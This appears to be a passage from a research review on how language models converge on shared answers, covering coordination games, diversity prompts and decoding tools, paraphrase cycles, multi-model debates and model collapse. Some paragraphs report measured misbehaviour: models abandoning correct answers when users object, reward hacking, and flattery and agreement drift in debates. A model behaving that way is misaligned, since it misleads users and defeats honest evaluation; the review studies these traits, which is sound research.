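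Models do less well at coordinating on multiple-choice questions. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reused 28 questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players had to pick an option, guess what someone else would pick, or coordinate. The seven open models in the main comparison agreed more than people when they simply picked, but their lead shrank when they had to guess or coordinate. On the Nottingham questions, people coordinated clearly better than the models. The models tended to choose options on these questions that were central in some way, such as a middle value, while people also used cultural cues. Telling the models to choose the most culturally relevant option brought them up to the human level or above.

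More reasoning didn't help in these games. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then took the first option on the list. The experimenters shuffled the options between runs, so two runs that both took the first option would often choose different answers.

### When success means choosing differently

Models are much worse at avoiding each other's answers. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded players for giving different answers, two runs of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people. The models had alternatives, since most could list close to 100 valid answers on topics that have that many. When they had to write out such a list and then choose from it at random, two runs matched only 12% of the time. Telling a model that the other player was an exact copy of itself lowered the matching rate by only about two percentage points.

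The models usually reasoned sensibly in writing, often concluding that they should give an obscure answer. But two copies with the same idea of what is obscure will choose the same answer. To differ reliably, they need either real randomness or some difference between them that both can use.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found the same weakness in games with written payoff tables. They told each of 13 models that it was playing with a copy of itself. A score of 1 meant the best possible joint result, −1 the worst, and 0 the result that standard game theory predicts for players who can't coordinate. Where theory allows several results, they set 0 at the worst one in which both players follow the same strategy. In games that rewarded the players for choosing differently from each other, several small open models scored below −0.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna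 scored at least 0.86. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, and if the prompt mentioned those numbers, a capable model could have used them to make different choices.

Larger groups were harder even when the goal was to match. In games between teams of two or three agents with two actions each, the best score on the matching game was 0.13, and most models scored below zero. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two commercial models out of these games because of cost, so we don't know whether stronger models would do better.

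### Asking a model or measuring others

One could also ask models to forecast their own behavior instead of having them play games. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to do this for nine tests, including one of how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Each model estimated its own rates in different situations, and the researchers checked whether the estimates rose and fell with the measured rates.

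When models had only a description of the situation, their forecasts of their own behavior were nearly worthless, with an average correlation of 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. Asking them instead about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions, gave 0.28, so the forecasts seem to reflect roughly how AI assistants behave and little that is specific to each model. The best method used only the average measured behavior of the other models, which correlated at 0.53 with the behavior of the model being predicted.

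These tests measure conduct rather than the choice of a tree or a cheese, but they also support predicting a model's behavior by measuring other models instead of asking it. This method has limits. The correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but −0.09 for one test of whether agents follow a company's policies. Most of the variation on the policy test was specific to each model, so other models' results were little help in predicting it.

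### What remains hard to predict

Forecasts are weakest for questions with no standard example. "Honesty" is the models' most common answer when asked for a virtue, but predicting it would be wrong three times out of four. Newer models are not much easier to predict on such questions. In categories where no answer took more than 40%, the newest model in each of Parikh's six lines averaged 2.51 bits, compared with 2.90 for the oldest. Where one answer took at least 80%, the newest averaged 0.48 bits and the oldest 1.04.

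We also can't predict the effect of a new wording from these studies. For example, we couldn't have known from them that models would choose diamonds so much more often when asked for "a precious stone" than for "a gemstone". The practical solution is to try the exact wording on a few models first. Since 18 rather unrepresentative models were enough to find the most common answer among 87 others in most categories, a small trial should usually work, except where the leading answers are nearly tied.

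## What happens when a prompt tells a model to avoid the obvious answer, and what does it cost?

Suppose a model asked for a condiment says "ketchup" with probability 0.90, "mustard" with 0.09 and "relish" with 0.01. A user who wants something less obvious rules out ketchup. If this removes ketchup and leaves the model's other preferences alone, the remaining probabilities grow in proportion:

p(a | not ketchup) = p(a) / (1 − 0.90)

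"Mustard" rises from 0.09 to 0.90, and "relish" from 0.01 to 0.10. Two such models gave the same answer about 82% of the time before the change and still do 82% of the time afterward (0.90² + 0.10²), even though both now avoid the obvious answer.

### The answer in second place

These numbers are invented, but real models behave in much the same way. Parikh took the categories in which at least 75% of the replies gave the same answer, set that answer aside and counted the rest. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment replies other than ketchup, Tesla 95% of the inventor replies other than Edison, broccoli 83% of the vegetable replies other than carrots, and mango 77% of the fruit replies other than apples.

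Each of these shares is calculated from a fairly small number of answers. A category has about 840 answers, so at most about 210 remain after removing the modal answer, and a model that always answers "mustard" supplies eight of them. The models also weren't told to avoid anything. They gave other answers because of random sampling or because their own most common answer was different.

Some models go much further down the list than others. For each model, Parikh counted how many of its different non-modal answers were the panel's second or third choice. The share was 82% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model in the census, 65% for Claude Fable 5, 33% for DeepSeek V3.2, and 18% for Phi-4. A conventional model therefore tends to give another common answer when it doesn't give the top one.

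Many models give the second most common answer when they avoid the most common one, so two models can often agree without being especially similar. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models for agreement on less common answers. After allowing for how often each model departs from the most common answer, 515 pairs still agreed more than chance would explain. After also allowing for how far down the ranking of answers each model usually goes, no pair did. Any two models share few rare answers across the 96 categories, so the test could easily miss a small effect. When Parikh pooled the pairs by model family, models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than expected. A user who wants a different rare answer may therefore be slightly more likely to get one from a model in another family.

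### Asking for something unusual

Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models to "Name an unusual fruit", and 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. The word "unusual" seems to have turned the request into a new question with its own typical answers. If it had only removed apples, most models should have said "mango".

When asked for an unusual fruit, the models gave 12 different answers, compared with 4 when the same panel was asked for any fruit. Based on each fruit's share of the answers, two people who asked for an unusual fruit would get the same one about 31% of the time. For the plain question, where "apple" took 83% in the full panel, the figure is at least 69%, so the instruction cut matching by more than half. This was only one category, and others might behave differently.

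Cody Collier directly tested telling models to avoid the obvious answer to requests for advice. According to Neely, the models all switched to the same second answer. Neely doesn't say what the second answers were or what share of responses they made up, so this supports the runner-up pattern but doesn't show how strong it is.

Avoidance worked better in Ballestero and colleagues' game, which rewarded models for giving different answers. Matches between different models fell from 36% to 8%. One reason may be that any flower or color was acceptable in the game, while only a few books or investments are plausible as advice. Another may be that differing was the game's only aim.

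### Five ways to ask for a fresher metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues tried avoidance on longer answers. They repeated their requests for metaphors about 12 topics, again with 15 models, using five rewordings fixed in advance. The first only added the word "creative". The second asked for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés, and the third for inspiration from an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then deliberately do something else. Each model answered each rewording 50 times per topic, which produced 45,000 answers.

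The researchers measured variety mainly by how many directions the answers' embeddings spread along. If λᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction *i*, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

participation ratio = 1 / Σ λᵢ²

Both equal 2 if the variation is split evenly between two directions. If one direction has 90% of it and the other 10%, they fall to 1.38 and 1.22. The third measure was the average distance between two answers.

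Each rewording beat the plain prompt in 80% to 92% of the comparisons across topics, measures and ways of pooling the models. The poet rewording had the largest effect, raising the average effective rank of one model's answers from 17.4 to 28.9 and that of all 15 models' answers together from 43.7 to 120.2. The rewordings also changed the length of the answers, to between about three-quarters and three times the usual. Length can't explain the gains, because the rewording with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

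The differences between models grew much less. The researchers averaged each model's answers and compared the 15 averages. The poet raised their effective rank only from 6.5 to 8.1, and the distance between them did not clearly increase. Most of the new variety seems to lie within each model's answers. That is useful to someone who asks one model many times, but less useful to someone who hopes a second model will have a different typical answer.

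More varied embeddings also don't necessarily mean more ideas, since two answers can both compare time to a river but differ in vocabulary and sentence structure. A language model therefore assigned each answer to one core idea. The table compares the plain prompt with the strongest rewordings.

| | Plain prompt | Strongest rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Most common idea, as a share of classifiable answers | 48% | 34–35% |
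| Most common idea, as a share of all answers | 39% | 18–20% |
| Answers that the labeling model couldn't classify | 20% | 39–45% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The most common idea clearly made up a smaller share of the answers. The number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but chance alone could easily produce that change. For the answers the labeling model could classify, the rewordings therefore seem to have redistributed them among roughly the same few ideas.

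The unclassifiable answers make this hard to interpret. They might contain rare ideas, in which case the number of ideas rose more than the table shows. They might also be vague or confusing metaphors that express no clear idea. Reading a sample would help to tell which.

The instruction to avoid what most models would write was no better than the poet by this measure, with effective numbers of 3.97 and 3.99, so a user doesn't seem to need a theory of what other models say. A company could add such a sentence to its system prompt, which is much cheaper than retraining. But if every company added the same sentence, their models might settle on the same new answers. The experiment collected separate answers, so it doesn't show how long the effect would last in a conversation.

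### Asking for several answers at once

A prompt can also ask a model for several answers instead of telling it what to avoid. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the theory that raters prefer familiar text, developed a method for this called Verbalized Sampling. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the prompt asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The model might give one joke a probability of 0.35 and another 0.25. A program then draws one joke according to the stated probabilities.

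This could help because the typical reply to a request for one joke is the joke the model tells most often, while the typical reply to a request for five has to include others. If so, the gain might come just from asking for a list, without the probabilities.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on simple questions with many valid answers. The table shows coverage, the share of valid answers that appeared when models could give up to 50.

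| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Request for all the answers | 89% | 90% |
| Same request, with probabilities | 90% | 84% |
| System-prompt version, without probabilities | 72% | 68% |
| System-prompt version, with probabilities (the original Verbalized Sampling prompt) | 79% | 69% |

Adding probabilities helped Llama somewhat in one version and hurt GPT-4o in the other. With both models, plainly asking for all the answers did better than the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, so most of the benefit on these questions seems to come from listing the answers. But coverage doesn't test the method's last step, in which a program draws one answer using the stated probabilities, and simple questions don't show how well the method works for stories or jokes.

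A list also helps little if everyone takes the first item. Schipper asked for ten names with the best one first. For a word game with falling letters, "Wordfall" came first in 33 of 59 runs across 19 models. Even for an indie game with no description, "Hollowlight" came first in 13 runs. In an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, having the model pick at random from its own list reduced matching, but the model still made the choice, so it may not have been very random.

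### Random numbers and personal details

Models are bad at choosing at random. In *Picking a Random Number*, Mihalik asked models to pick a random number between 1 and 6, and every major lab had at least one model that always picked 4. The other models also picked 4 most often, usually more than half the time. If a model picks 4 half the time and splits the rest evenly, two runs match 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 30% of the time, compared with 17% for two rolls of a fair die. So it is better for the user to roll a die, or have a program do it, and then tell the model which item to use.

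Some methods add variation through the prompt itself. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes one, String Seed of Thought, which adds random strings. Two users who send the same request then no longer give the model exactly the same input. How much this helps depends on how strongly the string affects the model's choice, since the model could still answer "ketchup" to both.

According to Neely, Collier found that giving models either a random number to choose with or specific details about the user changed their advice. Neely gives no figures for either, so we can't say which works better, but their effects should differ because details about the user can change which answer is best. A model using a random number picks among the candidates without regard to the user. A student who mentions loving fieldwork and disliking screens, for example, gives the model a reason not to recommend computer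 science.

Details work less well if many people give the same ones. Schipper's brief for the dungeon game mentioned ASCII and produced "Glyphfall" in 13 of the 59 runs, 11 times as the first choice. Nothing falls in the game. GitHub had no project called Glyphfall before 2026 and 15 by November. Each developer may have thought the name fitted their own game, but they had probably all described their games in similar words.

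### Changing how the model draws its text

In the condiment example, raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers the probability of ketchup from 0.90 to 0.79 and raises that of mustard from 0.09 to 0.17. Two models then give the same answer about 66% of the time instead of 82%. Most users still get ketchup, and most of the others get mustard. The setting has no effect on many commercial models.

A tool can also push a model away from its own usual text. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built one that first has a model answer the user's prompt 12 times. It averages the answers' embeddings to represent the model's typical answer. For creative writing, it also collects phrases that appear in at least two answers, such as "dystopian society". The user then sets a slider for how far a new answer should move away from the typical one.

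The new answer comes from two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion. At each step, the tool subtracts λ times the small model's raw score for a token from the large model's score, where λ is the slider's setting. In terms of probabilities,

p(token) ∝ p_large(token) / p_small(token)^λ

Suppose the large model gives one token a probability of 0.60 and the small model gives it 0.70, while a second token gets 0.10 and 0.05. With λ = 1.2, the first token scores 0.92 and the second 3.64. The second token becomes about four times as likely as the first because the small model gave it a much lower probability.

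On its own, this rule can also give nonsense a high score. If the large model gives a token a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the small model gives it 1 in 10 million, the token scores about 2,500, far more than the other two. Khan and Wester prevent this by excluding tokens whose probability in the large model falls below a minimum, which is 0.003 for creative writing. They also subtract 4 from the raw score of every token in the collected phrases, which divides its odds by e⁴, or about 55. This penalty applies wherever the token could appear, so "society" becomes rarer even outside the phrase "dystopian society".

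They compared the tool with ordinary sampling on 30 prompts. At λ = 1.2, the average distance from the typical answer in creative writing rose from 0.27 to 0.50, and the number of common phrases per answer fell from 1.70 to 0.08. Raising the temperature to 1.5 instead of using the tool made the answers more erratic but didn't consistently move them further from the typical one.

The distance between the tool's creative answers rose by only 23%, from 0.40 to 0.49, while their distance from the old typical answer rose by 85%. Khan and Wester reasonably take the smaller rise as a sign that the answers hadn't converged on a new typical answer. But the tool is better at moving answers away from the old typical one than at spreading them out, which is a milder version of the problem with durian. The experiment used only one large model, so it doesn't show whether the new answers differ from those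 of other companies' models.

### Quality, relevance and coherence

Researchers often don't measure whether the extra variety lowers quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* points out that most evaluations measure diversity or quality in isolation. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether their rewordings made the metaphors better or worse, so these prompts may plausibly lower quality.

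In the census, Phi-4, the most unusual model, gave many words that no other model gave. Parikh examined 22 of these by hand, and 15 were valid, such as "pectolite" for a mineral. Most of the other seven were words from outside the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Phi-4 wasn't asked for unusual answers, so this doesn't measure how much asking for them reduces accuracy, but it does show that a rare answer can easily be a mistake.

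A valid answer may also be less useful than the usual one. Magic Numbers reports that Gemini recommended terracotta for an adult's bedroom, while the other models recommended green, cream and greige. The tool's author found such outliers more often interesting than better, but describes this as an impression from a few questions, with no measure of quality.

Khan and Wester report the most detailed figures on what the user gives up. They measured relevance as the cosine between the embeddings of the prompt and the answer, and coherence by perplexity, which measures how poorly the large model predicts the text. A perplexity of 4.5 means that the model's uncertainty about each token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 4.5 equally likely tokens.

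| λ | Distance from the typical answer | Relevance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.184 | 0.559 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.253 | 0.510 | 12.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.325 | 0.481 | 42.8 |
| 1.8 | 0.365 | 0.461 | 72.2 |
| 2.4 | 0.370 | 0.458 | 92.2 |

The first increases help the most. Going from 0 to 0.6 adds 0.069 to the distance, while going from 1.8 to 2.4 adds only 0.005 and still makes the text more surprising. Relevance falls by 18% over the whole range. Without the minimum probability or the phrase penalty, perplexity reached about 54,000, so the subtraction rule can't be used by itself.

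Perplexity probably overstates how much worse the altered answers are for readers. It comes from the same model whose likely tokens the tool suppresses, so an answer that avoids those tokens almost has to have higher perplexity. When 16 regular users of AI rated the answers on a five-point scale, they scored the strongly altered ones higher than ordinary ones for coherence (3.92 against 3.48) and usefulness (3.60 against 3.10). They also scored them higher for originality (3.40 against 2.85), a sizeable difference but not a statistically significant one.

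These ratings are encouraging, but each system supplied only one answer per task, so one unusually good or bad text could affect the result. Thirteen participants treated coherence as a condition for using a text, and one said, "I would always choose coherence over creativity." Half of all participants worried that the tool could go too far.

### Computation and effort

Most of these methods also generate more text. Verbalized Sampling with five candidates writes about five answers for each one the user receives. Khan and Wester's tool first writes 12 samples of up to 128 tokens each, or up to 1,536 tokens in total, for a creative answer of at most 320 tokens. The small model also has to run for every token of that answer. If computation is proportional to a model's size, the first altered answer takes about six times as much computation as an ordinary one of the maximum length. Later answers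 to the same prompt could reuse the samples and would take only about a fifth more computation than usual.

The tool also requires the models' raw scores, so someone who only types into a chatbot can't use it. Rewording the prompt takes almost no work by comparison, though one rewording tripled the length of the answers.

The user's effort is harder to estimate. The user has to read the five jokes, supply the personal details or notice that a first suggestion is a common one. None of these studies timed people doing such tasks or measured how much privacy users lose by giving a chatbot more personal details.

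Showing users which answers are common doesn't necessarily make the choice easier, either. Khan and Wester showed users a map with a yellow zone around the model's typical answers. Before hearing an explanation, 6 of the 16 thought the zone marked the best answers, and only 4 understood that it marked similar ones. A user who thinks the zone marks the best answers could choose the ones the map was meant to help them avoid.

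### When the obvious answer is right

Avoiding the obvious answer can greatly reduce accuracy when a question has only one correct answer, but not when it has many, as with "Name a tree". Suppose the shared answer is correct on 80% of a set of single-answer questions. A model that always gives the shared answer scores 80%, while one that always avoids it scores at most 20%, and only if it answers all the remaining questions correctly.

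Investment advice lies in between, since there are many reasonable portfolios but also a well-supported default. In a Kent A. Clark Center poll of prominent economists, the great majority agreed that someone without inside information can expect to do better with a diversified, low-cost index fund than with a few stocks. An instruction to avoid the obvious would steer the user away from that advice.

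*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) gives an idea of how much the advice is worth. It compares the portfolios of investors who, at different times, adopted an American investment platform's new assistant, which runs on ChatGPT and Gemini. Adoption raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced return loss, the expected return that investors give up by diversifying too little for the risk they take, by 0.43 percentage points, or $43 on $10,000. For investors with less diversified portfolios, the reduction was 1.01 points.

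Baldinger didn't test a prompt that rules out index funds, so these figures can't show what such a prompt would cost an investor. The cost would depend on what the models recommended instead, which Neely's account of Collier's test doesn't include. An investor who replaced an index fund with bonds might give up little, while one who put everything into a single stock could lose far more.

The risk to accuracy is also unmeasured for longer texts. Khan and Wester chose a higher minimum probability for technical writing, 0.010 instead of 0.003, to protect factual accuracy. But their measures of relevance and coherence don't check facts, and a false explanation can be relevant and easy to read. When accuracy matters, asking for alternatives alongside the standard answer seems safer than ruling it out.

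## Where do models end up when they talk or rewrite for many turns?

A model asked to name a tree in a hundred fresh conversations starts from the same input each time. But when each reply becomes part of the next input, small tendencies can build up from turn to turn. This happens when a model rewrites its own text, when models talk to each other, and, much more slowly, when models train on text that earlier models wrote.

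### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

A long sentence can be paraphrased in a huge number of ways, so a model that keeps rewording a text could drift further and further from the original. Wang and colleagues tested this by having eight models each paraphrase a text 15 times in a row, working only from the latest version. In each round, the model wrote ten candidates, and the most probable one became the next input.

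One of the texts was a sentence about the filibuster, a tactic for delaying votes in the US Senate. In round 7, GPT-4o mini described it as a "safeguard" that keeps 51 senators from "dominating" the minority. In round 8 the model replaced those words with "protection" and "overpowering", and in round 9 it changed them back. The only difference between rounds 7 and 9 was the added word "simple".

To find such cycles in many texts at once, Wang and colleagues used the edit distance *d*. This is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Adding "simple" and a space takes seven insertions, and the longer sentence has 123 characters, so the distance between rounds 7 and 9 is about 7/123, or 0.06. The researchers then compared each version *T* with the one from two rounds earlier:

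τ = 1 − [1/(M − 2)] Σ d(T_i, T_{i−2})

*M* is the number of rounds, and the sum runs from the third round to the last. τ is 1 if every version exactly repeats the one from two rounds before. On English sentences, τ was 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B.

A model that stopped changing the text would also score 1, so τ alone can't establish a two-step cycle. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared every round with every other round. The even rounds resembled each other, as did the odd rounds, but the two groups remained different.

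### Why the cycle is hard to break

The task may explain this, because it requires the model to change the current wording but not to avoid the wording before that. If B is the model's most likely rewording of A, then A may well be its most likely rewording of B. Consistent with this, a version was much harder to predict from the next one than from the previous one in the early rounds, but after several rounds predicting in either direction was about equally easy.

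Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and told it to differ from both that and the current one. The model still looped, but now in a cycle of three steps, as we would expect if it returns to the most recent wording it is allowed to use.

Other reversible tasks gave similar results, with scores between 0.65 and 0.87 for polishing a text, clarifying it, making it more formal, and translating it back and forth. Translation has to alternate between two languages, so the interesting result there is that the text comes back nearly unchanged.

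The cycle survived when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they rotated among four models. Raising the temperature made the versions differ more, but the text turned into nonsense before the cycle disappeared. Other changes weakened the cycle:

| Change | τ without it | τ with it |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that demands more varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
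| Inserting or deleting 5% at random | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The pattern is still strong at a τ of 0.67. Versions two rounds apart differ by 0.33 on average, while a direct paraphrase differs from its source by 0.68.

Choosing a less probable candidate also weakened the cycle but lost some of the meaning. The main experiment always kept the most probable of the ten candidates, which favors repetition. Someone who generates only one paraphrase at each step should therefore see a weaker cycle than in the main experiment.

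This is the closest any of these loops comes to an attractor in the strict sense, a state that a process returns to after a small push. The alternation continued even though the 5% edits gave it a small push after every round. But each text has its own pair of versions, and the study didn't test whether several wordings of the same sentence all reach the same pair. So we don't know how many starting points lead to each cycle.

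### Measuring where a debate ends

A debate has no fixed meaning to preserve, so it could in principle go anywhere. Ko and Geiping gave each debater one side of a topic, such as zoos or the death penalty, and opened with a neutral remark. In self-play, seven models each debated a copy of themselves for 20 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so for 10 because of the cost.

The researchers computed an embedding of every reply and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that debates about zoos wouldn't look alike just because they mention animals. The resulting points trace each debate's path, which ends at the last reply. On a two-dimensional map, the paths start out together and then separate by model, even when both speakers have the neutral role of "discussant" instead of opposing sides.

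Endpoints seem to depend more on the model than on the topic, but the separation is weaker in the scores than it looks on the map. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to others with the same label than to points with different labels. It was 0.066 when the endpoints were labeled by model and −0.032 when they were labeled by topic. Both values are near zero, and subtracting the topic averages had already removed much of what endpoints on the same topic have in common.

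Ko and Geiping also divide the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by one model's own spread, and they read any score above 1 as separation. All eight models passed, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08. But they couldn't have failed. If *W* is the spread of a model's endpoints and μ their center, the average squared distance between the endpoints of models A and B is

W_A + W_B + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

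Dividing this by *W*_A always gives more than 1. Two models with the same center and the same spread would score 2.

The replies themselves provide better evidence. A separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated each reply for traits such as agreement, flattery and meta-commentary (talk about the conversation itself). Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 for meta-commentary in self-play, well above Qwen 3.5 at 0.12. Nvidia's Nemotron scored 0.84 for agreement, while Grok 4.1 scored 0.12. These ratings don't involve the embeddings, so the models seem to differ in ways a reader would notice.

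The debaters also rated six statements from 1 to 5 after each turn to report their stance. Without assigned sides, Grok 4.1 settled on the supportive side of the scale and Claude Haiku somewhat below the middle. In debates between different models, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward the middle, while Grok remained strongly supportive. Grok's replies sometimes grew similar to its partner's while the two still disagreed, so similar style isn't a reliable sign of a shared position.

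If these endpoints are attractors, they should bring different starting points closer together. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across the 20 topics shrank for three models, by 40% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It grew for the other five, and more than doubled for Claude Opus. Most models end up with recognizable habits, but their replies on different topics don't converge.

### Unequal partners

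Ko and Geiping then had different models debate each other. To measure influence, they drew a line from model A's usual endpoint to model B's, using each model's self-play debate on the same topic. They then checked how far along this line A's last reply fell after a debate with B:

α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

Here *s* is a self-play endpoint and *m* is an endpoint from the mixed debate. α is 0 if A hasn't moved toward B and 1 if it has moved all the way.

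The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, with the other models in between. Haiku moved less than each of its five partners, though its difference from Qwen was small enough to be chance. GPT-4.1 nano debated only GPT-4o mini, so the evidence that it is the most easily moved model comes from a single partner.

Some pull would appear even if the partners had no influence on each other. Each line starts from one self-play endpoint, which may by chance be unusually far from B, and a repeat of the same debate would then tend to land closer. Ko and Geiping calculated a baseline for sideways movement but not for α. The distance between the two debaters' last replies, which doesn't have this problem, was on average 24% smaller than the distance between the same models' self-play endpoints. This suggests that the partners did influence each other. The two GPT models ended 68%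 closer together, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash didn't get closer.

Models also picked up their partners' habits. Compared with self-play, they talked more about the conversation itself when debating Claude Haiku and flattered more when debating GPT-4o mini.

### Conversations about nothing in particular

In informal experiments posted on LessWrong in early 2026, two copies of a model talked for 30 turns instead of debating, after an opening such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." GPT-5.2 usually began to design systems and write rules for them. Grok 4.1 Fast went from excited talk to strings of invented words. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. Each model behaved roughly the same way after all five openings, and GPT-5.2 also ended in a loop when its only instruction was to talk about climbing.

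The finished OLMo 3 models had no signature. They talked about many subjects and often ended by saying goodbye over and over. But one checkpoint from partway through supervised fine-tuning ended all five of its conversations alternating between the same passages word for word, much like the paraphrase cycles.

One reader of the post found the openings "vaguely hippie-ish" and suspected that they invited spiritual answers. The experimenter somewhat shared this worry, and the climbing test resolves it only for GPT-5.2. Another reader noticed that the Claude Opus 4.5 speakers treated each other as AIs from the start, and wondered whether the system prompt was really the plain one described in the post.

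The same reader questioned a reply in which Opus claimed to have been a human all along. The reply began with the label that normally marks a human's turn, followed by a note that the conversation was over. The reader thought the model had slipped out of the chat format, and the experimenter had seen the claim only once. The program also prompts the models for another reply after both have said goodbye, so long farewells may only reflect their inability to end the conversation.

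A third reader measured repetition by compressing the transcripts, since repetitive text shrinks more. When GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok each talked to themselves, the transcripts shrank to between a tenth and a fifteenth of their original size, while transcripts of different models talking to each other shrank to about a quarter or a third. This fits the idea that talking to a different model delays repetition, but the comparison would be misleading if the files contained different numbers of conversations.

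### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the company's tests of the model. When two copies talked freely, they often ended in what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. A transcript quoted in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* ends with "Namaste", folded-hands emojis and stage directions such as "Perfect stillness".

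Later models no longer do this, at least as of spring 2026. That April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Every conversation opened by telling the models to act freely.

| Model | How conversations often ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 57% |
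| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end | 55% |

The bliss ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation. Consciousness also became less common as the main topic, falling from 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations to fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has no section on such conversations, so it doesn't show whether the later pattern continues in those models.

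One explanation for the bliss state is that each speaker slightly exaggerates the other's tone. Ko and Geiping credit this idea to Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, which compares the state to passing a picture through an image model repeatedly until it becomes a caricature. A small bias can grow quickly this way. For example, if 5% of replies would normally have a spiritual tone and each turn multiplied the odds of that tone by 1.25, the share would reach 98% after 30 turns.

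This would also explain how the ending could change so completely between versions. If training lowered the multiplier from 1.25 to just below 1, the spiritual tone would fade instead of growing, and another habit could take over. But nobody has measured the multiplier, and other explanations would fit the endings equally well.

Anthropic varied only the opening of the conversations. Many reached the same kind of ending, but Anthropic did not test whether a conversation would return to bliss if someone interrupted it with an unrelated question. Calling bliss an "attractor" is therefore still a guess, though a reasonable one.

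### Shared answers, separate endings

Models from different companies can all say "oak" and still end long conversations very differently, partly because a loop magnifies small differences. Two models may both give a spiritual reply 5% of the time and so look identical in a one-turn test. If the odds of such a reply are then multiplied by 1.25 each turn in one model and by 0.9 in the other, the share after 30 turns is 98% in the first and 0.2% in the second. One-word answers don't reveal these multipliers, because each comes from a fresh conversation.

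When Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average, they also removed whatever all the models have in common on that topic, so their map can show only differences between models. The trait ratings keep the common part, and they show that the models also move in the same direction. Across all the debates, agreement rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, even though most debaters had instructions to take opposite sides. Positive tone rose from 0.16 to 0.48.

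The models seem to share a drift toward friendliness but differ in what they do after that. Anthropic's results also fit this pattern. The most common ending across its models was an exchange of emojis, but each model had its own set that it used most often.

The individual habits probably belong to the models rather than to one experiment, since one of them appeared in two different settings. Anthropic found that in half of its free conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike Anthropic's other models, talked mainly about the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping found the same habit in debates about zoos and college fees, using different prompts and different scoring.

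### Training on model output

Training changes the model itself, while a conversation changes only the text the model is given and doesn't carry over to the next one. When models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, they can lose quality and variety, a problem called model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, compare this to a language passing from one generation of learners to the next. In theory, if all learners share the same bias and each learns only from the one before, the language drifts toward that bias wherever it started.

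The researchers tested this with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B over ten generations. In each generation, the model wrote 50,000 passages, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on those passages. Only the text passed from one generation to the next, so any change could persist only through that text.

Rare forms disappeared first. Guo and colleagues sorted 50 kinds of sentence construction by frequency. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original entropy, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Uncommon irregular verbs became regular by the third generation ("wrung" became "wringed"), while the common form "went" mostly survived.

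The researchers also measured how systematic the language was, meaning how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar. For example, "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The bank offered a loan to the farmer" have matching roles and matching grammar, which raises the score. The table shows the results for Llama 2.

| Starting text and filter | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
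|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Artificially regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Natural text, best 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The score's rise before its fall is the most distinctive result, because a simple loss of quality would lower the score from the start. Only selecting good passages prevented the fall. A larger model selected them by testing whether a reader could answer questions about a passage, summarize it and find it consistent. Keeping a random 70% of passages led to a score of 0.33, about the same as keeping all of them.

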